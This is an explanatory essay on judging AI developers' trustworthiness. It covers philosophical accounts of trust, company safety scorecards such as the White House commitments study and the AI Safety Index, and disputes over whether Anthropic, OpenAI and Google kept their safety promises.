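# Judging an AI developer's trustworthiness from its record

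## What it means to call an AI developer trustworthy

An AI developer is a company that trains AI models and offers them to others to use. Well-known ones include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their models write software and carry out long tasks for users, and several of the companies publish plans for when a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Many people who will never see inside these developers therefore have a practical reason to ask how far they should rely on them. Philosophers and management researchers have long asked the same question about friends, doctors, banks and employers, and most of the useful concepts come from their work.

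People who ask whether an AI developer is trustworthy may need different predictions about it. A job applicant wants to know whether the safety team she might join will still have staff and computing power in two years. A regulator wants to know whether the company's incident reports are complete. A business customer wants to know whether the company will keep client files confidential when they are run through its model. A legislator wants to know whether the company would keep its voluntary promises if a competitor overtook it, because if so, there is less need for a law. The company could easily satisfy the customer and disappoint the legislator. Yet all four get most of their evidence from the company itself, which runs the tests, holds the unreleased models and internal messages, and decides what to publish.

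### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry treats trust as an attitude of the person who relies on someone, and trustworthiness as a property of the person relied on. People can trust someone who is untrustworthy or mistrust something that deserves trust. Investors trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff, and some parents mistrusted the MMR vaccine, and both groups suffered for it. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a 2009 lecture, Onora O'Neill objected that public debate said a lot about trust and very little about trustworthiness. Pollsters had found in 2007 that 90% of British respondents generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, while 18% trusted journalists to. O'Neill argued that such figures give nobody a reason to believe a particular doctor or doubt a particular journalist. A survey showing that most people trust some AI company,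 or that most don't, would be just as little help to the job applicant.

O'Neill's remedy is to narrow the question. People usually need to know whether a certain claim is true or whether an institution will keep a certain commitment, rather than whether it is trustworthy overall. To judge this, they look for evidence of honesty, reliability, competence and motivation in the matter at hand. The encyclopedia entry quotes a formula that expresses the same idea, "A trusts B to do X". The claim that an AI developer is trustworthy is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the developer is trusted to do. O'Neill also cautions that examples of good or bad conduct cannot show that an agent is trustworthy or untrustworthy in general, so neither admirers nor critics of an AI company can establish its general character from one kept promise or one leaked memo.

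Most philosophers also hold that trust is more than reliance. Katherine Hawley's *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations* gives the example of a camper who relies on a tent to keep her dry. If the tent leaks, she has no reason to resent it, but she may well resent the friend who promised to mend it. Hawley took from the philosopher Annette Baier the idea that trust leaves a person open to betrayal, while mere reliance leaves her open only to disappointment.

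Hawley argued, tentatively, that we would lose little by asking only whether an organisation is reliable, as we would of a tent, and not whether it is trustworthy, as we would of a friend. She compared an official statement to a reading from a complicated machine. When the reading is wrong, we can resent the people who built or ran the machine, even if we don't know their names. In *Trusting groups* (2023), Matthew Bennett replied that the distinction between trust and reliance also applies to organisations. Someone who dislikes the profit motive in the drug industry can still rely on it to produce a vaccine quickly, without trusting the drug companies. Bennett takes trust to be confidence that the other party will act out of a commitment. An organisation can keep its commitments even when all its staff change, or be too dysfunctional to keep any despite being full of decent people.

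If an AI developer behaves well because a law or a large customer compels it, the good behaviour will probably last about as long as the compulsion. Good behaviour that comes from commitment is more likely to survive a change in incentives. A regulator can often settle for reliable behaviour, whatever the motive, because it has some say over the compulsion, but a job applicant has none and needs to know what the company would do without it.

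Russell Hardin (2002), in *Trust and Trustworthiness*, explained trustworthiness in the fuller sense in terms of self-interest. One person has reason to trust another when the other wants their relationship to continue and so has reasons of their own to take the first person's interests seriously. Hardin called this "encapsulated interest". It fits business customers fairly well, since the developer wants them to renew their contracts, but it fits bystanders badly. The victim of an attack that someone planned with a model's help may never have had a relationship with the developer. The encyclopedia entry raises a further objection with the example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well, but only because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. He serves the interests they can see but ignores one they can't. The entry concludes that Hardin has described only reliability.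 An AI company's customers are in a similar position to these women with respect to anything the company does out of their sight.

*How to be trustworthy* (Hawley, 2019) defines trustworthiness as avoiding unfulfilled commitments. For an AI developer, a commitment is a public statement that it will or will not do something, on which others may rely. Hawley also counts assertions as commitments, because to assert something is to promise to speak truthfully. On this account, a developer that misreports a test has failed in the same way as one that promised a test and skipped it.

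People can mean well and still be untrustworthy by this standard. Hawley's *(Un)trustworthiness and (In)competence* (2015) describes the "terribly nice person" who cannot refuse a request and so misses deadlines, and the overconfident person who overrates his own skill. It also describes an opposite vice, the over-caution of people who avoid breaking promises by only ever offering to try. The commitments account has trouble with this vice, because a developer that promised nothing would have few commitments to break, yet few people would call it trustworthy for that reason.

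### Ability, benevolence and integrity

A model from management research covers some of what a tally of promises leaves out. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that it will do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control it. They distinguished trust from predictability. For example, a boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but employees respond by withholding bad news rather than trusting him with it.

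Mayer and his colleagues reviewed earlier research and identified three characteristics that make a party trustworthy. Ability is skill in a particular area, and it does not carry over to other areas. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is adherence to principles that this person finds acceptable. The principles must be acceptable because a company openly devoted to profit above all else would otherwise count as having integrity just for being consistent. Mayer and his colleagues treated each characteristic as a matter of degree and argued that each can vary separately from the others. They had in mind one individual's trust in another at work, so applying the model to whole companies stretches it, but the characteristics can still vary separately, as the following three invented developers illustrate.

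Larch is a small laboratory whose founders care about the public and keep their word. They promised to check whether each model could help someone make a biological weapon, and they do. But nobody on the staff knows how to draw out everything a model can do, so a dangerous model passes. Larch has benevolence and integrity but lacks ability.

A developer can have ability and integrity without benevolence. Quill, for example, is expert and honours every contract and published policy. Then it learns from its own data that lonely users are becoming dependent on its companion chatbot. No promise or law covers this, so Quill carries on as before.

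Suppose the staff at an AI developer called Tern are skilled and sincerely want AI to go well for everyone. They are also convinced that the world will be safer if Tern stays ahead of its competitors. When an outside review that Tern had promised threatens to delay a release, the managers quietly drop it because they believe this is best for humanity. Tern lacks integrity, but interviewing its employees would probably not reveal this, since they could truthfully describe their good intentions.

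Mayer and colleagues expected integrity to matter most early in a relationship, when a person can learn about the other party's record from third parties but has had too few dealings with it to judge its goodwill. Most outsiders stay at that stage with an AI developer indefinitely. That may be why people argue more often about whether these companies kept a promise than about whether they were competent to keep it.

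### What developers publish

Much of the evidence on all three characteristics comes from a few kinds of company document. One is the frontier safety policy, a developer's published rules for testing its strongest models and responding when they become dangerous. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. A typical policy defines a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk without new safeguards. It sets out how the company will test for that level, which safeguards it will add, and in many cases when it will halt if the safeguards aren't ready. One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

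METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve policies that existed that December. Nine included conditions for halting a release, and eight included conditions for halting development. Seven included an intention to test in a way that does not underestimate the model's capabilities. All twelve included provisions for revising them, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP).

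The wording of these frameworks varies as much as their contents. Meta wrote that if a model reached its critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk, "we will stop development". xAI described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". Hawley's two vices are a fair guide to reading such sentences. A firm promise may be more than the company can deliver, while a hedged one is hard to break and therefore hard to rely on. The promises are also no longer purely voluntary, because California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework of this kind and comply with it. However, the clause on thresholds that METR quotes requires a description of the developer's approach and does not set a threshold.

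A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a new model, covering the model's abilities, the tests the company ran and the risks it found. Some developers also write risk reports, which periodically assess the dangers their models pose, sometimes with outside review. A behaviour specification describes how a developer wants its models to behave, for example which requests they should refuse and whose instructions come first. OpenAI calls its version the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. When a model departs from its specification, the company may have been deceitful, but it may equally not know how to train the behaviour it wants.

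In Bennett's example, residents who suspect a factory of polluting the river can take the company at its word, read the figures it files with the regulator, or test the water themselves. Relying on an AI developer's frontier safety policy is like taking the company at its word. A system card is mostly evidence that the developer has chosen and presented. Testing a released model directly is the closest equivalent to testing the water, but it gives little information about models the developer hasn't released.

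O'Neill observed that the information produced to hold an institution to account is often unintelligible to the people who must decide whether to trust that institution, and gave the example of consent forms that patients sign without understanding. Similarly, a technical system card may help an external evaluator, meaning an organisation outside the company that tests its models or reviews its safety claims, without helping a business customer. Simplified rankings are easier to read, but O'Neill warned that they rest on assumptions the evidence doesn't support. The scorecards that now grade AI companies may have the same problem.

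### How much a piece of evidence is worth

According to O'Neill, trustworthiness is hard to judge in principle because the untrustworthy must hide what they are for their deception to work. A dishonest developer will therefore publish much the same reassuring statements as an honest one. Economists call such statements cheap talk because they cost the speaker almost nothing, whether or not they are true. A costly signal is an action that a developer without the claimed intention would find too expensive to take. Holding back a finished model for months while competitors sell theirs might qualify. The strength of a signal depends on how much more it would cost an insincere company than a sincere one, rather than on its total cost. A large gift to safety research may be weak evidence of sincerity if it comes from a rich company that would gladly have paid as much for the publicity.

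The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports the claim that a developer is trustworthy in the stated matter. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the developer is trustworthy in that matter, divided by the probability of seeing it if the developer is not. Suppose, with invented figures, that 40 of 100 developers can be relied on to test their models properly before release. Of these 40, 38 (95%) publish a page declaring that safety is their highest priority, as do 54 (90%) of the 60 unreliable developers. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.90, or about 1.06. Of the 92 developers with such a page, 38 are reliable, so seeing the page raises the probability that a developer is reliable only from 40% to about 41%.

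A missing page would be more informative. Only two of the eight developers that did not publish one are reliable, so a missing page lowers the probability that a developer is reliable to 25%. Now suppose that 12 of the reliable developers (30%) and three of the unreliable ones (5%) delay a profitable release to finish their tests. The likelihood ratio is 30% divided by 5%, or 6, and a developer that delays has an 80% probability of being reliable.

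The arithmetic is easy when the percentages are given, but nobody can look them up for real companies, and people who have read the same documents disagree widely about how an untrustworthy developer would have behaved. Four views of how to proceed have come out of that disagreement. Some people would grade every company's public record against the same list of indicators, because even self-serving documents can be compared. Others expect competition to weaken any promise that becomes expensive to keep, whatever the people who made it intended. A more sympathetic group thinks commitments must change as knowledge does, and would judge a company on whether it revises them openly, gives reasons and fully discloses its risks. A fourth group would prefer to rely on laws, audits and outside testing rather than judge a company's character at all.

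## The case for grading companies on their public record

Most outsiders know more about some AI companies than others. A job applicant may have read one developer's safety policy and a news story about a leak at another, and know nothing about a third. Graders try to correct for this by publishing a scorecard, which grades several companies on the same list of indicators. Each indicator is a specific question, such as whether a company pays outsiders who report flaws in its models.

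Grading companies on the same questions lets readers compare them and notice missing information. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) graded 16 companies that had made safety commitments to the US government. All 16 had reported what their models could do, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of an arrangement for sharing non-public information with a government.

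Graders also hope that companies will compete for marks. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, argued on AI Lab Watch, a scorecard and blog, that a company that takes a good safety measure should announce and demonstrate it, because it then gets the credit and other companies may follow. There is some precedent for grades having an effect. Wang and colleagues cite Kogen (2024), who studied an older index of technology and telecommunications companies and found that it gave campaigners clear, newsworthy material.

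It is harder to show that grades change what AI companies do. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth between the last two editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), after publishing a more detailed safety framework. But new legal duties in Europe and the United States were also approaching, so Meta may have written the framework for regulators rather than graders.

### Checking a single commitment

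Grading a company on whether it keeps its promises requires checking each promise, which takes more work than a finished table suggests. The checker has to find the exact text and establish who made the promise, what it covers and when it is due. The checker must then decide what evidence would show that the company kept it, and find out the current situation. A long-running dispute about access to models in Britain shows what can go wrong.

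In 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not let the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI models, examine their newest models before release. The AI Safety Newsletter repeated the report as a sign that the companies had not kept their commitments. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* stated as fact that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had committed to giving the AI Safety Institute this access.

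The nearest thing to an agreed text is the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), issued on 2 November 2023 at the AI summit at Bletchley Park. It names ten participating companies and units, including all four of those. It also includes the view that tests for harmful capabilities "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed", but this appears in a paragraph about governments' responsibilities. The companies recognised the importance of collaborating on testing and expressed a "shared ambition" to put the session's outcomes into practice, but they did not commit to handing over a model.

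In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then UK prime minister, announced in *PM London Tech Week speech* (Sunak, 2023) that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had "committed to give early or priority access to models" for research and safety. On the day of the Bletchley statement, he described a "landmark agreement" to work together on testing new models before their release, and welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access" that Britain already had (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*). A UK government press release was more cautious, mentioning only an agreement that governments have a role in seeing that outside testing happens. All three are government accounts of what companies agreed to, not statements by the companies.

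The scope is just as unclear. A company could give "early or priority access" by letting British researchers use a model before other researchers, even if the model had already been released. Neither the speeches nor the statement said which models were covered, how long testers would have, or whether they would get a model without its safety filters. The only date was the institute's own target of having its tests ready for the models due out in 2024.

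Stein-Perlman suspected that the labs had never promised early access, and that the supposed agreement was just the Bletchley session, which was "devoid of specific commitments". Stein-Perlman also acknowledged not having heard anyone at the labs deny making the promise. Their silence is only weak evidence that they made it, because a company has good reasons not to contradict a prime minister it is still negotiating with. But if a company knows that officials are counting on a promise it never made and doesn't correct them, it gets credit for the promise without being obliged to keep it.

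Anyone checking whether companies gave access in practice would want a list of major models that shows when each was released, when the institute received it, and what kind of access the institute had. The kind of access matters because Stein-Perlman believed that Google DeepMind, the one company credited with sharing a model in 2024, had provided only a version with its safety training and filters in place. The government does not publish such a list. When a member of Parliament asked about recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, AI minister Narayan replied in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the government gives no running commentary on which models it can test.

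The public evidence is therefore patchy. The AI Security Institute, as the body is now called, lists a joint British and American evaluation of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its 2024 release. Google DeepMind did not give the institute early access to Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, according to *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*. In September 2026 Anthropic reportedly kept Mythos 5.1 from the institute, which had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* described this as the first time the institute had missed an Anthropic model. But the AI Safety Newsletter reported in 2024 that Anthropic had released Claude 3 without prior British testing.

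Later that September, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The US government reversed the policy in October, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The institute now receives models before release under voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, and was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October.

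A careful tracker would record that the government reported this promise, that nobody has traced it to a company's own words, and that access has been frequent but incomplete and was in place as of October 2026. A grader who wrote "broken" in 2024 would have marked down three companies for a commitment that nobody could show they had made. The tracker would also need a note on September 2026, because withholding a model at its own government's request is little evidence of whether a company keeps its word.

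### Sixteen companies and eight promises

The commitments to the White House are easier to grade because the text is public, though nobody set up a way to monitor whether the companies kept them. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made the commitments in July 2023. Eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to have testers attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect their model weights, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to mark AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on their models, research risks to society, and use AI to address problems such as climate change and cancer.

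Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each tied to words in the original text. For example, they split the commitment on risks to society into four indicators, which covered empowering trust and safety teams, advancing safety research, advancing privacy and protecting children. They used an AI search tool to help gather documents the companies had published by 31 December 2024, and left out leaks and press reports. A company earned the point for an indicator only if its own publications showed that it had done what the indicator described.

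Two of the four authors separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and recorded a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Much of this agreement could be due to chance. About half of the final scores were yes, and two coders who each guessed yes half the time would agree on about 240 combinations. The actual agreement was roughly halfway between that number and full agreement. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague commitments, and they sharpened their criteria as disputes came up.

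OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, or 83%. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The mean score was 52% according to the published abstract by Wang and colleagues, and 53% according to another version of the paper.

The top six companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safety of the most advanced models. Members averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. Members may well take the commitments more seriously, but seven companies also earned a point for belonging to a forum that shares information on risks, mostly by belonging to this one. That accounts for only a few percentage points of the nearly 34-point gap. A company's type of business probably accounts for more, since Wang and colleagues note that some commitments made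 little sense for signatories that largely don't develop models.

The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who stole a copy of the weights would have the model. The abstract gives an average of 17% for this commitment, with 11 of the 16 companies at zero. However, Palantir gets all three points for weight security in the paper's detailed scores, while the text lists it among the zeros. With Palantir's points included, the average is 23% and ten companies have zero. Either way, most of the signatories had published nothing about their security that satisfied the coders.

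A zero on the security indicators does not show that a company's security is poor, since it may have good reasons to keep its defences secret. Stein-Perlman had the same difficulty when scoring Google for AI Lab Watch, and asked readers to suggest criteria that would capture what was good about its security. Wang and colleagues reply that each security indicator was met by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more without helping a thief.

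Some high scores are just as hard to interpret. Fourteen companies got full scores for marking AI-generated audio and images, but eight of the 16 signatories make no models that produce either, so they satisfied the indicators automatically. Companies also got credit for constructive steps that their other conduct contradicted. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-protection organisations, even though Wang and colleagues point out that the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

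A yes-or-no score also hides how well a company did something. A year after the first signings, Stein-Perlman judged in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders to report some flaws, but not jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards). The promise was worded so loosely that this arguably complied, and Wang and colleagues later gave all three companies the point for including AI systems in their reward schemes.

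### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, relies on expert judgement instead of yes-or-no scores. Its index comes out twice a year. The Summer 2026 edition, the fourth, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains.

The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026. They used company documents, press reports and safety benchmark results, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered it. Seven outside experts in AI safety and governance then read the evidence and gave letter grades in the domains they knew. The institute set no fixed weights within a domain, so one reviewer could give the most weight to a company's legal structure and another to its protection of whistleblowers. The institute averaged the reviewers'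 grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get the overall score.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
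| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

One passage in the index's text gives OpenAI an overall C+, but the table lists a C. The table is consistent with the published scale, on which a C+ is worth 2.3, slightly more than OpenAI's score of 2.28.

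Anyone can approximately recompute a company's overall score from its letter grades. Anthropic's are worth 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55, a little below the published 2.66. An average of letters comes out too low because the institute averages the exact domain scores but prints the highest letter that each score fully reaches, which slightly understates most scores. For example, OpenAI scored 2.54 for risk assessment, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. That is closer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+, but the table shows a C+.

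The reviewers' comments are more useful than the letter grades for finding gaps. The reviewers found that no company had run human uplift trials (controlled experiments that measure how much a model helps people do harm) on the models under review. Almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI disclosed that some outside testing finished only after it had been using a model widely within the company. A regulator could ask a company about each of these findings at their next meeting.

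Reviewers could also mark a company down when its conduct contradicted its documents, which Wang and colleagues did not do. For instance, the index rates Meta's whistleblowing policy as reasonable, but reviewers lowered Meta's grade because the company had enforced an agreement that barred someone from criticising it. But readers can't check the reviewers as closely as they can check Wang and colleagues, who released the reasons for all 480 scores. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's B for governance came from reviewers who agreed or from averaging an A and a C.

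### Other trackers

AI Lab Watch graded the leading developers on their efforts to prevent catastrophic risks and listed their commitments on a separate page. According to the Future of Life Institute, the site was last updated on 15 September 2025, so it is now useful mainly as a historical record.

SaferAI, a non-profit research organisation, rates the risk management in companies' published safety frameworks and updated its ratings in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also grade safety frameworks. They gave their own grades, but they used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence. Any agreement between the two would therefore be weaker confirmation than agreement between fully independent investigations.

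The index is also the most current check on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to develop frontier safety policies. Mistral signed, but according to the Future of Life Institute, it still had not published a policy in mid-2026. Graders are best placed to make findings like this because the promise has a text and a named signatory, and anyone can look for the document.

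### Why the two scorecards have different leaders

OpenAI leads the scorecard by Wang and colleagues, and Anthropic leads the index. The companies may have changed in the 17 months between the two cut-off dates, but the scorecards also measure different things. Wang and colleagues measured whether companies had documented following through on their promises to one government. The index measures how responsible a panel of experts considers a company's practices, whether or not the company promised them. One indicator is whether the company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

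OpenAI's lead in the earlier scorecard is also tiny, at 25 points to Anthropic's 24. Anthropic scored nothing on the commitment to address society's greatest challenges, which covers areas such as climate research and worker training, while OpenAI earned two of the three points. Without that commitment, Anthropic would lead 24 to 23. If each of the eight commitments counted equally, regardless of its number of indicators, OpenAI would lead 85% to 77%. The coders initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, so a one-point difference between two companies means very little, though the gap between these two and Apple is more meaningful.

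A reader deciding whether to rely on a company on a particular issue should look at the scores for that issue rather than the total. A job applicant who worries about being punished for raising a concern can compare the governance grades, where Anthropic has a B, OpenAI has a C, and no other company has better than a C-. A business customer with confidential files would learn almost nothing from those grades and would do better to look at the user privacy indicator.

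### Depending on what companies disclose

Both scorecards depend heavily on what the companies choose to publish. Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they could not find adequate evidence, whether a company had done nothing or had not disclosed what it did. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges the same difficulty, and its reviewers disagreed about how to interpret missing information in the governance domain. Some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there.

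The survey adds to the problem because answering it is itself one of the 37 indicators, and the five companies that answered hold the top five places in the index. xAI skipped the survey for the first time since the first edition and fell from fourth place to seventh, though reviewers had many other complaints about it. More responsible companies may be more willing to answer questions, or companies that answer may simply give reviewers more to credit, and the grades alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

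A more serious weakness is that the graders have to take companies' honesty for granted, though it is a large part of what outsiders want to find out. The institute says it "must assume official reports are truthful". Tern, the invented developer that quietly dropped an outside review, would therefore keep its mark for promising one until somebody found out.

Some indicators also reveal more about a developer than others, and total scores tend to hide this. Every company in the study by Wang and colleagues reported its models' capabilities, which is good marketing, so that indicator could not distinguish reliable developers from unreliable ones. OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government by signing agreements that let a US government institute test their models. A company with something to hide would have more reason to avoid such an agreement than to avoid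 advertising what its models can do. The agreement is therefore better evidence of reliability, but each indicator is worth one point out of 30.

The graders can answer much of this. Wang and colleagues argue that using only official disclosures is fair because each company then controls its own score. They also don't treat disclosure as proof. They praised Anthropic for publishing a page that matches each of its commitments to its actions, but said the page did not show that Anthropic had met their standard. They propose better promises that would specify a goal and the evidence that would show it had been met, fit the company's business, and require a public report, for example six months later.

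A specific published claim also gives employees, journalists and courts something to compare with events. A developer that lies about a test in a system card takes a risk that it would avoid with a vague statement about caring for safety. Detailed disclosure is therefore riskier for a dishonest company than for an honest one, as long as somebody has a reasonable chance of discovering the lie. That chance may be small for tests that the company runs entirely in-house.

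The reply works better for low marks than for high ones. If a developer promised to publish a document and nobody can find it, an outsider can see the failure without access to the company. A high mark shows that the right documents exist, but a well-staffed company can produce those even if its practice is poor. It also describes the company only as it stood at the cut-off date. By the summer of 2026, the institute was reporting that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause. These four included the three companies at the top of its table.

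## The case for expecting promises to give way to competition

The index's reviewers called this retreat from pause pledges "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for more than two decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, thought people should have expected it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that, as far as he could recall, whenever an AI company promises to do an expensive safe thing later, "they renege as soon as the bill comes due". He allowed one exception, for a person rather than a company.

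Mikhail Samin, an AI safety advocate, came to a similar conclusion about Anthropic. In November 2025, Samin argued that its leaders had broken or quietly dropped promises, told different people different things, and lobbied against the kind of regulation they claimed to want. Samin considers the company untrustworthy and thinks its staff and applicants should treat it as an ordinary competitor in the AI race unless it adopts much stronger governance. Samin also thinks the other leading developers are worse.

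### How competition wears a promise down

The argument starts from the timing of promises, with past conduct as further evidence. A company usually makes a safety promise years before it has to act on it, when the promise requires little sacrifice and attracts recruits, investors and goodwill. By the time it must act, the company is larger and has more to lose by keeping the promise.

Anthropic told investors that its annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026, according to a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai (Liu, 2026, *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*). That is more than $5 billion a month, so if holding back a model cost the company a tenth of its sales, each month of delay would cost over $500 million. Anthropic was far smaller in 2023, when it first promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind. The penalty for breaking that promise has not grown with the company.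 No court enforces a voluntary pledge, and as Mowshowitz points out, the enforcement mechanism was that people would get angry.

Well-meaning leaders may still break a promise to pause if, like the managers at the invented developer Tern, they see a costly pause as bad for the world as well as for the company. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave a reason of this sort when the company dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, saying it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that once a company decides the race goes better with it taking part, it can never decide to stop racing.

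Investors add to the pressure even without making demands. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledged in a message about taking money from Gulf states that the hope of further investment gives investors "some soft power". Competitors can also add pressure by releasing a product. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept in its releases, according to an internal presentation that leaked in early 2023. At about the same time, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI subsidiary DeepMind, was publicly urging competitors to be more cautious.

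If this argument is right, companies will keep the promises that are easy to keep and drop those that would let a competitor get ahead, even if they made all of them sincerely. A new developer with no record would be no more likely to keep its promises.

### Three promises and what became of them

The longest-running dispute is over whether Anthropic promised not to push the capability frontier, that is, not to release models more capable than everyone else's. Samin reports that two early investors, Dustin Moskovitz and Nishad Singh, came away from dealings with Amodei believing that it had. The pseudonymous writer Gwern described a conversation with Amodei in October 2022 and understood from it that Anthropic would build frontier models for research but release only second-best ones to the public. Ruben Bloom recalled Anthropic employees saying in 2022, as a reason to worry less about the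 company, that it "commits to not push the frontier". In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and advertised that it beat its peers on most common benchmarks.

All of this rests on private recollection. Some Anthropic employees later said the idea was a strategic priority at the time but never an explicit commitment. The closest public statement, from 2023, does not settle the question. In it, Anthropic wrote that it must make every effort to keep safety research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology, but also that too much caution would leave safety researchers working on outdated models. Oliver Habryka, one of the company's most persistent critics, concedes that most of the evidence for a promise is private and therefore ambiguous to outsiders.

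A grader could not fairly record this as a broken promise. But several people formed the same belief without first discussing it with each other, and the company gained from it. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, accepted that talk of not pushing the frontier had mattered more than the Responsible Scaling Policy in recruiting people who cared about safety. Mowshowitz, who shared the impression, saw no sign that anyone at Anthropic had tried to correct it. One critic whom Samin quotes listed possible explanations, from investors reading too much into Amodei's words to Amodei lying to them. For most of these explanations, the critic gave much the same advice, which was to discount reassurances that Amodei gives in private.

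OpenAI made its best-known safety promise in July 2023, when it publicly pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to its new Superalignment team over four years. The team was set up to work on controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. Half a dozen sources told Fortune (2024) that the team never received anything close to that share, and that its computing power came out of a regular budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter. OpenAI broke up the team in May 2024, less than a year after making the pledge.

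The wording required less than most people assumed, because the 20% applied only to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Suppose, with invented figures, that OpenAI had secured 100 units by then and had 1,000 in the fourth year. Handing over all 20 promised units that year would take 2% of its computing power. One of Fortune's sources said nobody ever told the team whether to expect 20% every year, 5% every year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the total at the end.

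If OpenAI meant the last of these, it has until July 2027 to deliver, and nobody can yet prove that it broke the letter of its promise. That does little for the researchers who joined the team expecting the computing power, because the team no longer exists. Anyone who had asked OpenAI for a yearly schedule in 2023 would have learned a lot, even if it had not provided one.

Google made the third promise when it bought DeepMind in 2014. Hassabis turned down higher offers in order to get, among other things, an ethics board to oversee how Google used the technology. This is the exception Yudkowsky had in mind, because Hassabis gave up money for safety. Yudkowsky says Google then broke its promises about the board. Newspapers reported the plan for a board at the time of the sale, so the evidence for it is more than one person's recollection. But Google has not published the agreement or named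 the members, so outsiders can't compare what it did with what it agreed to do. The case does show how quickly the power to enforce a promise can disappear, because DeepMind's founders could no longer threaten to sell to another company once they had sold to Google.

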